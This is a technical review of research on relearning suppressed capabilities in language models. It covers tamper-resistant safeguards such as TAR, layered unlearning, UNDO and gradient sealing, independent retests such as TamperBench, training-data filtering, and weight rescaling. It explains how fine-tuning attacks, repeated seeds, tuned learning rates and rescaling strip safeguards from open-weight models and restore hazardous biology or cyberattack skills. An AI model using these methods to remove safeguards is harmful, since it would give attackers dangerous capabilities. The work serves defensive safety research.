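| Reteaching | Exaggerates it | Yes, if the control gets the same data |
| Practice with the test format | Exaggerates it | Partly |
| Relearning in the wrong format | Conceals it | No |
| Unsuitable attack settings | Either | No |
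| An original without the same training | Exaggerates it | No |

Comparing against the control removes the effect of reteaching, because anything the new data can teach also affects the control's score. But if the data teaches the skill very quickly, both models reach the target at almost the same time, which can hide faster relearning. The difference is easier to see when data is scarce or the test uses held-out facts. To check, Marosi and Antal restored the signal for only a tenth of the replies.

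The control only partly accounts for the effect of format practice, because suppression may have damaged the model's ability to answer in that format. Relearning would then repair damage that the control never had.

### The minimum for a convincing report

To show that suppression itself makes a skill easier to relearn, researchers need to compare the suppressed model with the original model and a control that was never taught the skill. All three need the same further training and a target score above the original's starting score. The original isn't essential if the claim is only that the suppressed model needs less training than a model learning the skill for the first time.

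A study should report each model's whole learning curve in both tokens and steps, and list warm-up separately. It should test several targets and seeds, use the best learning rate for each model, and evaluate often enough to tell the models' recovery times apart. Starting scores should match where possible, and measures of general ability should show that neither model has collapsed. Some test questions should cover facts the models can't learn from the relearning data, and the models should answer these in more than one format.

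## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning so easily undoes ordinary unlearning and refusal training, researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Most of these safeguards start from a suppression method such as RMU and then change the weights further, so that an attacker needs more training to restore the capability. They can slow relearning considerably when they work, but a safeguard that goes wrong might make the model relearn faster than an undefended one.

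### What a claim of tamper resistance asserts

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares claims of tamper resistance to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or less common tools.

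For a model, the claim states a recovery time, usually in training steps, for a stated set of attacks. If $T_a$ is the recovery time under attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, the model's resistance is

$$T = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} T_a,$$

because a real attacker will use whatever works fastest. Testing more attacks can lower this number but never raise it, so a developer's own figure is at best an upper limit. The claim also needs a stated cost. Replacing all the weights with noise would make any model perfectly resistant, and useless.

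These claims matter most for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these measures don't work once somebody has downloaded the weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026 points out that developers can't recall open-weight models, that the safeguards on them are easier to remove, and that people can use them without monitoring. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and even that may delay attackers less than it used to. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that attackers with a capable AI model can leave much of the engineering to it, so a safeguard can do little more than raise their costs.

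### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and first suppressed its hazardous knowledge with a method much like RMU. Then they trained it for 750 more rounds. In each round, the algorithm fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would and measures how well the safeguard holds. It then calculates what change to the attacked weights would have made the safeguard hold better, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack.

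If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the safeguard survives an average attack, and the second preserves the model's other abilities. Moving a change from the attacked weights to the original ones is a shortcut, because tracing each weight's exact effect through a whole attack may not be feasible.

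The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, after which the loss fell as usual. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about the next token of hazardous text worked better, and eventually thwarted the simulated attack throughout.

They then tested the model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long. The undefended model answered 70.5 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. With RMU, the attacks raised the score from 31.2 to 64.9 percent on average, but with TAR only from 28.1 to 35.2 percent. However, TAR also sharply lowered the score on unrelated subjects, from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

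Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from up to 5,000 in the earlier version that Qi and colleagues examined. They also acknowledge that TAR held up less consistently against methods such as LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. An attacker needs to exploit only one of these weaknesses, which the average of 35.2 percent partly hides.

### Protecting the surroundings

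An attack with few steps usually ends close to where it started. If the skill is missing not only at the released weights but everywhere near them, the attacker has further to go. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply this idea through sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique for finding flat regions of the loss. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is a loss that is low when the skill is absent, the objective is

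$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \epsilon) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

At each step, the algorithm searches within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights for the change $\epsilon$ that would restore the skill most. It computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the actual weights. This takes far less compute than TAR because it simulates only one small step rather than a whole attack.

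Fan and colleagues report that this and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance, including on WMDP. Other groups have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues attacked their small language and arithmetic models for 40 steps and then for 500, and found that the sharpness-aware models lost much of their protection in the longer attack. It also isn't obvious that smoothness should help, since Dang and colleagues suggested that it made their noise-trained models relearn faster. However, they smoothed the model's behaviour on the retain set, while Fan and colleagues smooth the suppression itself.

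### Several locks instead of one

Deeb and Roger showed that training on some forgotten facts restores others. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, so removing it for a few facts removes it for all. They propose making the model build several such mechanisms instead.

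Suppose the forget set has three parts, A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C. Next it unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally it unlearns all three. Because the model still has to answer questions about B and C during the first stage, it needs a mechanism that suppresses only A. That mechanism should stay in place if an attacker later trains the model on C.

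Qian and colleagues tested this with RMU on Zephyr-7B and the WMDP questions. They retrained the model on one part and recorded its best accuracy on the others, so their claim is about how much of the capability returns, not how many training steps that takes. The table compares ordinary and layered RMU when the attacker trains on multiple-choice questions or on raw text. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

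| Attacker trains on | Tested on | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Raw text: ordinary | Raw text: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The part that the model unlearned first is much better protected, at least against an attacker with questions. But the last part recovers more than under ordinary RMU in all four comparisons. An attacker with material from part A would do better against the layered model than against the ordinary one. The difference is only four to six percentage points, and both suppressed models stay well below the 64 percent that other researchers measured for the original Zephyr.

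The method also gets harder to apply as the number of parts grows. With $k$ parts, the model has to keep $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of them apart.

### Damaging a copy and repairing it

Lee and colleagues' matched students had shown that a model can have the right outputs and still relearn quickly because of its weights. Their own defence, UNDO, therefore changes the weights throughout the network. The name stands for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs". First, they suppress the skill with an ordinary method. Then they damage a copy of the suppressed model by mixing its weights with random ones:

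$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original is lost. The final step is distillation, which repairs the damaged copy's general abilities by training it to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs on ordinary text. Since the suppressed model doesn't display the unwanted skill, its outputs contain nothing the copy could use to rebuild it.

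The method is ordinary unlearning when $\alpha$ is zero, and it amounts to training a new network when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one. Settings in between let a developer use more computing power to get more resistance. Damaging the network matters more than using random weights to do it, and shrinking the weights can also work. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80 percent of the computing power needed to train that model, and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data. The protection held in attacks of 500 steps.

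The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO ($\alpha = 0.25$) to Gemma-2-2B and tried seven kinds of attack on its WMDP knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it also lowered the average score on MMLU, the broad exam, by 4.88 percent, and other robust methods offered a similar balance of protection and ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little training, because the repair used text equal to just 0.015 percent of the model's original training data, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the small experiments. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the strong version working on hazardous knowledge, and it would take far more compute than ordinary unlearning.

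### Sealing the gradients

A model learns through its gradients, so a developer could try to shrink the gradients it would need to learn a forbidden skill. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because suppression alone can leave those gradients large, as it did in the toy network with two weights.

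In a real network, the method works on gates, the units that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. The gradient passing through a gate with input $u$ contains the factor $\phi'(u)$, the slope of the gate's response. For the type of gate in Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$. Its size falls to about 0.05 at $u = -4$ and 0.001 at $u = -9$, so a gate with a strongly negative input hardly learns.

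The method first trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material and records which gates' inputs rise most. It then returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those inputs below a chosen threshold, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving other abilities. Li and colleagues checked that training on the developer's material identifies the right parts of the network. The parts that changed most in learning it also tended to change most in learning the attacker's material, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But when they stopped the top 10 percent of these parts from learning, the attacker's gain fell by only 24 percent, so the model evidently had many other ways to learn the attacker's material.

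The gates also do not stay sealed. In a Qwen model with two billion parameters, sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates from 0.40 to 0.31, but ten epochs of attack (about 130 steps) raised it to 0.37. During the attack, the share of forbidden answers that the sealed model reproduced, on the paper's measure, rose from 3.4 to 5.4 percent. The undefended model's share rose from 6.0 to 6.9 percent, less than half as much. Li and colleagues accordingly claim that the sealed model scores lower throughout the attack, not that it learns more slowly.

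On the WMDP biology questions, the sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1 percent after 125 attack steps, while the undefended model scored 65.4 percent. Ordinary RMU scored almost the same as the sealed model in this test, at 34.8 percent, yet McKinney and colleagues fully restored the suppressed capability in an RMU version of Zephyr with 200 training steps on Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their WMDP attacks, which were probably too weak to distinguish good safeguards from poor ones.

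### What other researchers found

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an older method, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and data, but shuffled the order of the examples and repeated the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They found the same weakness when they reran TAR's original tests with new random seeds.

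This follows from the minimum in the definition of resistance. If a single attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a safeguard defeats 80 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reports only one run can easily miss the weakness, while an attacker loses little by trying again.

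Qi and colleagues also found that other small changes could alter the results drastically, such as a different implementation of the same training procedure or a slightly different prompt in the test. They used only the kinds of attack the developers had said they were defending against, so the failures are stronger evidence against the safeguards. They acknowledge that both methods may still make attacks harder for some attackers.

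In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, with nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit on lost ability, one model reached a high score for harm while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent, which would have left it of little use to anyone.

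Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models of seven and eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the five defended versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had released, TAR did best, lowering the score under the worst attack by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

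Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of these models. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7 to 9 percent, and attackers could still bring the average harm to at least 0.70.

The defences did better against the kind of attack their developers had in mind. When only 2 percent of the attacker's data was harmful and training stopped after 64 steps, a tuned version of the Booster defence lowered the harm score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no tuned defence got the score below 0.82, so a defence that resists the attacks it was designed for can still offer little protection against others.

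TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing, so its results don't directly show how well TAR achieves its main purpose, which is to slow a model's relearning of lost knowledge. It also reports how much harm an attacker can achieve, not how many fine-tuning steps it takes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result to survive other researchers' attacks is several hundred.

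*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights to get around its safeguards, since they can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

A developer can also assume that attackers will succeed and test how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and cyberattacks. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for "high" capability in both areas, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. This kind of test doesn't depend on any safeguard lasting, but it is reassuring only about the models tested, and only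 if attackers can't train them better than OpenAI did.

### Did any defended model fall faster?

In most of these tests, the defended model ended below the undefended one or roughly level with it. The exceptions come closest to showing that a safeguard helped the attacker.

Tamirisa and colleagues' tests of refusal produced a result that resembles rebound. They fine-tuned an ordinary refusal-trained Llama 3 model in five ways, and afterwards jailbreak prompts succeeded 72.5 percent of the time. When the same model also had circuit breaking, the prompts succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, so the more heavily protected model ended up less safe. But the figures in the paper's text don't quite match those in its table, and the result is an average without a learning curve, so it can't show which model lost its safeguards sooner.

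TamperBench compares instruction-trained models with their base models, which have not been trained to refuse. After the attacks, the instruction-trained Llama models were more harmful than their base models, clearly at one billion parameters but only slightly at three and eight billion. Among Qwen3 models, the base models were more harmful. The two kinds of Llama model refused at similar rates, and the difference in harmfulness seems to come from better-written answers. Instruction training teaches a model to write useful answers as well as to refuse, so the Llama result is poor evidence that training the models to refuse helped the attacker.

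The most interesting exception is in Li and colleagues' main results. They took six models that had never seen 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, and trained nine versions of each against those authors, using a different defence for each version. Gradient sealing was one of the nine. They then taught the defended and undefended models 200 facts about the same authors. The defences had used 200 other facts about these authors in one version of the experiment, and the same 200 facts in the other. The table counts how many of each model's nine defended versions were ahead of the undefended one.

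| Model | Other facts: ahead on average in epochs 1–3 | Other facts: ahead at epoch 5 | Same facts: ahead at epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 9 | 9 | 0 |

When the defence had used other facts, 11 of the 54 defended models were ahead of the undefended model early in the attack, and 30 were ahead by the fifth epoch. Twenty of them had started behind and then overtaken it, as the strict claim requires. This case also resembles the test proposed earlier for contrastive features, because these models learned to avoid a subject they had never been taught and then learned it.

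The result is less dramatic than it looks. Most of the leads are small, and the largest is five percentage points. Li and colleagues used one random seed throughout and compared all nine defended versions of each model with the same undefended run. If that run happened to go badly, all nine would appear to be ahead, which may have happened with the largest Qwen model.

The defended models had also received extra training on questions about TOFU's other authors, to preserve their general ability. That training alone may have prepared them to learn more questions of the same kind. The comparison doesn't test this possibility, because it doesn't include an undefended model with the same extra training.

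Li and colleagues also report the highest score each model reached while it kept 90 percent of its general ability. On this measure, eight of the nine defended versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat the undefended one, by up to 42 points. The cut-off probably exaggerates the difference. If the undefended model fell below it a little earlier in training, anything it learned afterwards would not count.

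The last column of the table suggests that a safeguard is unlikely to help an attacker when it has suppressed the very facts the attacker wants. In that case, only 7 of 54 defended models were ahead at the fifth epoch, all of them from two defences that had hardly slowed learning even at the start. Many of the others were far behind. The attacker first had to undo the suppression, and any benefit from the extra training was apparently too small to make up for that. In the WMDP test, where the original model already had the knowledge, every defended model was still at least 25 points behind it in biology after 125 steps.

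## Filtering the training data as a safeguard

If a model relearns a suppressed skill faster than it would learn it from scratch, a developer can try to filter the training data so that the model never learns the skill. In the direct comparisons on medicine and chess, never-taught models took longer to learn a skill than unlearned models took to relearn it. But a filtered model may still be easy to teach, so whether filtering works as a safeguard depends on the total amount of training an attacker needs.

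### Models that never read the papers

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with the same design and settings but different data filters. They used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and compiled a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the web text used for most of the training and 9 percent of the more specialised text used at the end. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the last stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so only 5 percent of the specialised text was removed. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

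The table gives scores before any attack. The second column leaves out 405 WMDP biology questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. The third uses text scoring, in which the model does not see the options. Random guessing would score about 25 percent in every column.

| Model | All biology questions | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
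|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The strongly filtered model scored at chance when the answer options were hidden, but still about ten points above chance when it could see them. It may have known enough ordinary biology to rule some options out, or found shortcuts that the researchers had missed. Training an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice items raised each one's score by only about two points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the low scores.

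They then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set, a total of 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still finished noticeably below the unfiltered model. Before the attack, an unfiltered model with circuit breaking had scored about as low as the filtered ones, but it returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned no hazardous biology from it.

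*Deep Ignorance* counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. This standard is lenient, since a filtered model could gain most of the missing knowledge and still pass. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, because the researchers stopped once it scored about 50 percent on the full test. A more knowledgeable model would have left a larger gap to close.

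The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the computing power required would stop few attackers. The researchers concede that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect a lack of good training data to limit attackers instead. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its questions and documents, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This seems right for engineered pathogens but less convincing for skills that people discuss openly online.

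Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. On 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the hazardous papers, the filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when an attacker fine-tuned the model first and then provided the abstracts.

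Filtering may also work better against knowledge than against behaviour. The same researchers attacked models that another group had trained on data cleaned of harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model can learn toxicity or compliance with harmful requests without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can catch.

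### The falling cost of a withheld skill

A model often learns something about a withheld skill from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal measured how much by comparing a chess model that had no training signal for replies to check with a fully taught model that was equally good at other moves. The untaught model's odds of choosing a legal reply were about 13 percent of the taught model's early in training and 1.4 percent late in training. By this measure, the filter becomes more effective as the model improves.

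Meanwhile, the skill takes fewer tokens to teach as training goes on. In the test with country capitals, Marosi and Antal restored the training signal to two seven-billion-parameter models, each at six points during training. At the three earliest points, neither model reached the target within the test. At the three later points, one model needed 15, 11 and then 1.8 percent of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needs, and the other needed 22, 12 and then 1.1 percent.

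The two trends are compatible because an improving model learns most of the knowledge related to the skill and lacks only a small piece. Some of the chess models trained only on games without any checks. When they met their first check, their top-ranked legal reply was the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games, close to the 68 to 71 percent for fully taught models. The untaught models' main error is to give probability to moves that ignore the check. In one such model, restoring the signal quickly moved probability away from those moves and left the ranking among legal replies unchanged.

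According to Marosi and Antal, filtering hurt medical ability more in the larger of Rathi and Radford's medical models, but restoring it took less than 0.2 percent of the pre-training tokens, and that share shrank as model size increased. If the share keeps shrinking, a filter that protects one generation of models will protect the next one less well.

Marosi and Antal also question how much can be concluded from the *Deep Ignorance* attack, because its 300 million tokens were only 0.055 percent of the number used in pre-training. Their Rust experiment went further in relative terms. The filtered model started at 52 percent accuracy, against 76 percent for the unfiltered model, and closing nine tenths of that gap took 13 percent of the tokens needed from random weights. The filtered model also learned to write working code. Before training on unfiltered text resumed, 18 percent of its attempts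 at 212 programming tasks compiled, against 45 percent for the unfiltered model. After both models trained on 500 million more tokens, 37 percent of the filtered model's attempts compiled, against 41 percent for the unfiltered model.

But these percentages refer to different kinds of text. Rust made up about 0.2 percent of the unfiltered text, so the 500 million tokens contained roughly 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used only papers on hazardous biology, so it had nearly 300 times as much text on its target subject. By that measure the biology attack was larger, and the filtered models still fell short.

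Rust may be easier to add than biology knowledge. Other programming languages prepare a model for it, and the filter had let through 259,000 tokens of Rust, about 12 times as many as the model later needed to close half of the gap. The biology test requires details that a model must have read somewhere. Capitals are a better analogy for such facts, but in that experiment Marosi and Antal removed only the training signal and left the names in the text, so the models had still read them.

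The Rust result also comes from a single run, and that model had trained on only about four billion tokens. If general progress were all that mattered, the *Deep Ignorance* models, which trained on 550 billion, should have needed even less training to learn what had been filtered out. In 12 smaller models trained without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, the share of the usual text needed to close half the gap showed no trend with model size. The evidence that missing knowledge takes less training to teach is therefore strong for narrow skills as training progresses, but weaker for whole subjects as models grow. Intermediate versions of most *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so this could be tested directly on hazardous biology.

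### The same outputs at a different speed

A second challenge concerns parameterization, the particular set of weights that expresses a function. The toy network with two weights outputs $ab$ for an input of 1. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$. For a small step, the output therefore changes by

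$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta g\,(a^2+b^2).$$

With $a = b = 1$, the output is 1 and the factor in brackets is 2. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1/4$, the output is still 1, but the factor is about 16. The second version therefore moves about eight times as far in one step, although both versions give identical answers beforehand.

Large language models can also be rescaled without changing their outputs. Each attention head, the part of a layer that determines how much one token draws on another, multiplies a "query" by a "key". Multiplying all the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product the same, so the outputs don't change. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no training.

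In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did this to the strongly filtered and the unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, then trained both on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
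|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model fully closed its gap in training accuracy with the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it slower to learn than the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous papers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for parameterization.

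The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The models had just practised the training questions, so accuracy on those questions partly measures memorisation. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered model 60.0 percent, with rescaling having closed about 60 percent of the original gap. With only 100 held-out questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so even the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The three seeds varied only the order of the training questions, so they don't reduce that uncertainty much.

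The comparison is also uneven, since a fair one would use the fastest version of each model. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but tested the unfiltered one only at its original scale and at a scale that slows it. If $\alpha = 8$ also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reopen. Slowing the unfiltered model adds little resistance, because an attacker can reverse the rescaling in one pass.

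The attack settings may also exaggerate the effect. All the runs used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. In the toy network, an attacker could match the rescaled version's first step by raising the learning rate eightfold. Many attackers would use Adam, an optimizer whose first steps are about the same size for every weight, regardless of its gradient. The output would then change in proportion to $a + b$, which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 4.25 for the second, so the rescaled version's advantage would shrink from eightfold to about twofold.

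The experiment does show that the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model depends partly on how their weights are scaled. *Deep Ignorance* warned that stronger attacks than its own probably exist and invited others to stress-test the models. Such tests can now include rescaling with little extra effort. A fuller version would try several scales and learning rates on both models and train for 10,000 steps on the hazardous papers, as the original attack did.

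### What removing information guarantees

Rosati and colleagues also prove, more generally, that meeting Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal cannot guarantee that a model will take many steps to recover. That definition requires the weights to reveal nothing about the missing answers.

The counterexample has one weight. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the right answer is $Y = X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs zero for every input and reveals nothing about the answer:

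$$I(Y; aX) = 0.$$

An attacker then trains the model to give the right answer, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$. The slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so a single step with learning rate 1 sets $a$ to 1, and the model answers correctly. Perfect filtering can produce this same model if $a$ starts at zero and the safe data trains only other weights. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, but recovery still takes one step. So if all we know is that the weights contain no information about the harmful data, we can't guarantee a minimum recovery time of more than one step.

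Adding a second weight shows that a model whose output contains no information about $X$ may recover very quickly or not at all. If the model outputs $abX$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always zero, but the model recovers in one training step. With $a = b = 0$, the output is also zero, but so are both gradients, so ordinary training never changes the weights. An attacker could still make training work by changing either weight by hand.

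A model can also retain information about a harmful example without being able to relearn it quickly. For example, suppose a model is a single number that starts at zero. One harmful example with the label $Y = \pm 1$ moves it to $0.1Y$, and each later safe example shrinks it by 10 percent. After 50 safe examples, it is about $0.0005Y$. An attacker could still read the label from the number's sign, but retraining the model on the harmful example would take almost as many steps as training a model that had never seen it. In a related experiment, Rosati and colleagues gave a model with 160 million parameters the same amount of training on a task at different points in a longer run. The model tended to relearn the task faster when that training had come later.

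The proof considers only the number of training steps and assumes the attacker has the training data. Removing information still protects against an attacker who lacks the data. If the weights contain no information about a set of facts, and the facts can't be inferred from anything the attacker trains on, no amount of training will produce them. *Deep Ignorance* relies on this protection when it treats data as the bottleneck. The protection is weaker for skills made of general rules, because a few examples may be enough for the model to learn the rest, as in the chess models.

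Parameterization also affects comparisons between suppressed models and controls that were never taught the capability. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then scrubbed its ability to recognise two of the topics. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to recover, while a copy without the topic training took 75, so savings were negative. They then rescaled one of the scrubbed models with $\alpha = 32$, which left its outputs unchanged but cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25. That would make the savings positive.

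This was one run, and Rosati and colleagues didn't rescale the control. The control was also much worse at recognising the other topics. They chose the best of three learning rates for each model, but the highest worked best for both, so an even higher one might have helped the unscaled model. Even so, a researcher who finds that a suppressed model relearns faster or slower than a control should check whether the difference remains after rescaling.

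### Suppression during pre-training

The strongest safeguard at the pre-training stage may be to combine data filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (2026) suppressed a target subject during pre-training. The resulting models needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as many fine-tuning tokens to learn the subject as models trained on filtered data. The suppressed models were slightly worse at predicting general text, and a fair comparison should also count the extra computing power that suppression used.

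If this result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that suppression generally makes a skill easier to learn, because here suppression made the skill harder to learn than filtering did. The reason is unclear. The suppressed models may have known less about the subject, or organised what they knew in a way that slowed later training. Given the results on rescaling, it would also be worth testing whether suppression keeps its advantage over filtering when an attacker can rescale the weights.

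### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a related idea to a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts in the three-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one. We would expect this if general programming skill can largely substitute for practice at attacking software.

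K3.1 Pro may not be filtered in the same sense as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as built on the same base model as its predecessor and different mainly in post-training. If so, Moonshot presumably removed the material only from the post-training data, and whatever the base model had learned about cyberattacks is still in the weights.

Maier notes that Moonshot promised at the launch to publish the weights by 4 November. The hacking score doesn't measure how easily someone with those weights could restore the missing 9.5 points. Material on cyberattacks is much easier to find than papers on engineered pathogens, so a shortage of data would protect this model less. Its size may protect it more, since fine-tuning three trillion parameters takes far more hardware than the two GPUs that were enough for *Deep Ignorance*. A useful test would be to fine-tune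 the model on material on cyberattacks and count the tokens needed to reach 90.5 percent on the same hacking test.
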